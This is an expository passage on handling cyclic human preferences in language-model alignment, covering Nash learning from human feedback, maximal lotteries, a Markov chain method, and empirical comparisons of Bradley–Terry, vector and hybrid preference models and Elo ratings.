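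A preference model predicts which response wins each comparison, but these predictions don't determine which response to give. In the three-response example, every response loses to another. In 2024, Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback, which treats the choice as a game between two players. Each player chooses a policy, meaning a probability for each response, and its payoff is the chance that annotators prefer its response to the opponent's. At the Nash equilibrium, neither player can increase its payoff by changing only its own policy.

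The equilibrium in the three-response example is a policy against which a, b and c each win half the time. Let A, B and C be the probabilities that the policy gives these responses. Response a's win rate is 40 percentage points above half against b and 10 points below half against c, so a wins half the time overall when 0.4B = 0.1C. The same condition is 0.4A = 0.1C for b and 0.1A = 0.1B for c. So A and B are equal and C is four times as large as either, which gives A = 1/6, B = 1/6 and C = 2/3.

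The fitted reward ranks a first, but a policy that always gives a loses 6–4 to one that always gives c. The equilibrium never loses on average to any policy. It depends only on the win rates, so comparing some pairs more often makes the estimates of their win rates more accurate without changing the target. If the dataset contained several copies of c, they would split its 2/3 probability.

If a language model produces the responses in the equilibrium proportions, the pairs b–c and c–a each occur four times as often as a–b. This is the case w = 4, where the fitted rewards are equal. A developer who kept refitting the reward model to the current language model's outputs would have no reason to move away from the equilibrium, although large updates might keep overshooting it.

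Voting theorists have studied this kind of mixture since the 1960s as maximal lotteries. If one response beats every other by a majority, the lottery always picks it. In Xing's example of uneven attention, the lottery would pick A, the majority winner, whereas the logistic fit prefers B. If annotators rank every response and all prefer x to y, the lottery never picks y. This is because x does at least as well as y against any opponent, and strictly better against one that might play x or y. If y had a positive probability, x would therefore win more than half the time against the lottery, which is impossible at an equilibrium.

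### What the mixture costs

*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* criticises Nash learning as too pessimistic because it optimises against the worst possible opponent. Against an opponent that picks a, b and c equally often, always giving a wins 60% of the time, while the equilibrium wins only 50%. The equilibrium gives up those ten percentage points to avoid the 40% win rate that always giving a would have against an opponent that always gives c. A chatbot may not face such an opponent in use. The equilibrium would also give b to one user in six, although nine in ten annotators preferred a.

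The equilibrium can also change abruptly with small changes in the data. If c beat a by only 51–49, the equilibrium would give c about 78% of the time, but if a beat c by 51–49, a would beat both other responses and the equilibrium would give a every time. The fitted rewards change smoothly as the win rate crosses 50%. A developer who wants the equilibrium therefore needs accurate win rates for close pairs, which take the most labels to measure.

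The usual penalty for moving away from the original language model smooths out this jump. The table shows the result when the original model gives each response a third of the time and the penalty is the KL divergence with a weight of 1. The penalised game uses log-odds as payoffs.

| Method | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted reward, no penalty | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Fitted reward with penalty | 48% | 21% | 31% |
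| Nash equilibrium, no penalty | 17% | 17% | 67% |
| Nash equilibrium with penalty | 44% | 16% | 40% |
| Markov chain | 42% | 21% | 37% |

With the penalty, the two approaches largely agree, and both give *a* most often. They differ sharply only when the penalty is weak.

The last row comes from the method in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*. The method starts with a response from the original model and repeatedly replaces it. The probability of moving from x to y is proportional to the original model's probability of y times an exponential of how strongly annotators prefer y to x. If we measure this strength in log-odds, the exponential is the odds. In the example, 84% of steps from b go to a, because the odds of a against b are 9 to 1. The policy's probability for each response is the long-run share of time the chain spends there.

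If a Bradley–Terry reward matches the log-odds exactly, the first step of this chain and the penalised Nash equilibrium both give the usual penalised solution for that reward. The paper also proves that when the cyclic part is small, the chain and a standard algorithm for the Nash equilibrium behave almost identically. Their first step is close to ordinary RLHF with each response's average score as its reward. The second step introduces the cycles and captures most of their effect. So if cycles are as weak as they seem to be in the Chatbot Arena votes, these methods amount to a small correction to a scalar reward.

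### Policies trained with richer models

Standard reinforcement learning needs a number for each response, which a reward function supplies directly. Zhang and colleagues get such a number by averaging a response's score against a sample of the current language model's outputs. This average log-odds is much like the least-squares reward, but they recompute it as the language model changes, so a response's reward depends on the outputs it is currently compared with.

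They prove that the gap to the equilibrium shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T rounds if training solves each round exactly. The theorem applies to the average of the policies across all rounds, but their experiments test the policy from each of three rounds separately.

Those experiments used two algorithms and two sizes of preference model to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct. GPT-4-Turbo then compared the trained model's answers with a reference model's. Training with the vector model gave a higher win rate than training with Bradley–Terry in all twelve comparisons, by 0.7 to 4.9 percentage points. But it also led to longer answers, which language-model judges tend to favour. When the win rate was corrected for length, the vector model did worse in ten of the twelve. In the most extreme case, answers averaged 3,249 tokens, compared with 1,969 under Bradley–Terry, and the vector model's win rate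 was 3 points higher before the correction but 1.4 points lower after it.

Huang and colleagues report better results for their hybrid. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, it had a win rate of 46.8% with preference models built on Gemma-2B-it, compared with 40.9% for Bradley–Terry and 42.1% for the vector model. When they used the same preference models to train the larger Gemma-2-9B-it, the hybrid's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval was 52.2%, compared with 48.8% for Bradley–Terry.

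These are the strongest results for modelling cycles in trained policies, but the training schedule makes them harder to interpret. In round t, the hybrid multiplies the reward part of the score by 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic part by 1 − 1/√t. The cyclic part therefore has no effect in the first round, and in the third and last round the reward part still has almost four times its weight. The best policy came from relying mainly on a scalar reward and introducing the cycles gradually. All the judges were language models, so the scores don't show whether the policies served people with circular preferences any better.

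### Why sparse data favour a single number

Richer models have more parameters to estimate from the same comparisons. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) studied this trade-off in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* using Elo ratings, which are Bradley–Terry rewards updated after every game. A statistical test rejected the Bradley–Terry model on all eight of their datasets, which included chess, tennis, StarCraft and Chatbot Arena. They then had several rating systems predict each game's result before updating on it.

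The best system with one main rating per player predicted better than a vector model on seven of the eight datasets. In tennis, for example, plain Elo had an average loss of 0.624 nats, compared with 0.637 for the vector model and 0.682 for a table of separate win rates for each pair. On Chatbot Arena, the three were almost level, at 0.6607, 0.6611 and 0.6619. The vector model came first only on Hearthstone, a card game, where the dataset covers just 27 types of deck with about 4,600 games each.

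Tang and colleagues explain the pattern by splitting a system's total loss into two parts: the loss of the best fixed ratings in hindsight, and the extra loss while the system is still learning. A richer model lowers the first part but usually raises the second, which dominates when each player has few games. In simulations, Elo did better with sparse data and the richer systems with dense data.

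This is good evidence against assuming that a more expressive model will predict better, but it is only indirect evidence about cycles. The simulated players had a consistent order, even though their win probabilities didn't follow the Bradley–Terry formula. Rejecting that formula on the real datasets doesn't show that those datasets contain majority cycles. However, Tang and colleagues report that sparsity also mattered for Blotto, a game in which players divide troops between battlefields and strategies often beat each other in cycles.

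After T labels, each additional parameter adds roughly 1/(2T) nats to the expected loss on a new comparison. Xing's Chatbot Arena data have 74 pairs of models, so a separate win rate for each pair needs 74 parameters, compared with 31 for rewards on 32 models. With 15,001 votes, the 43 extra parameters add about 0.0014 nats to the expected loss per vote. Representing the cycles reduces the loss by about 0.0009 nats, which is the 0.0013 bits that remained after Xing's data were corrected for noise. The scalar ratings should therefore predict new votes slightly better until there are about 24,000 votes.

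In the three-response example, cycles matter much more. If the observed shares are the true ones, matching them lowers the loss by 0.095 nats per comparison and needs only one extra parameter. By the same rough rule, that parameter is worth adding after about two labels per pair. But with one labelled pair per prompt, a preference model can learn a cycle only by generalising from other prompts.
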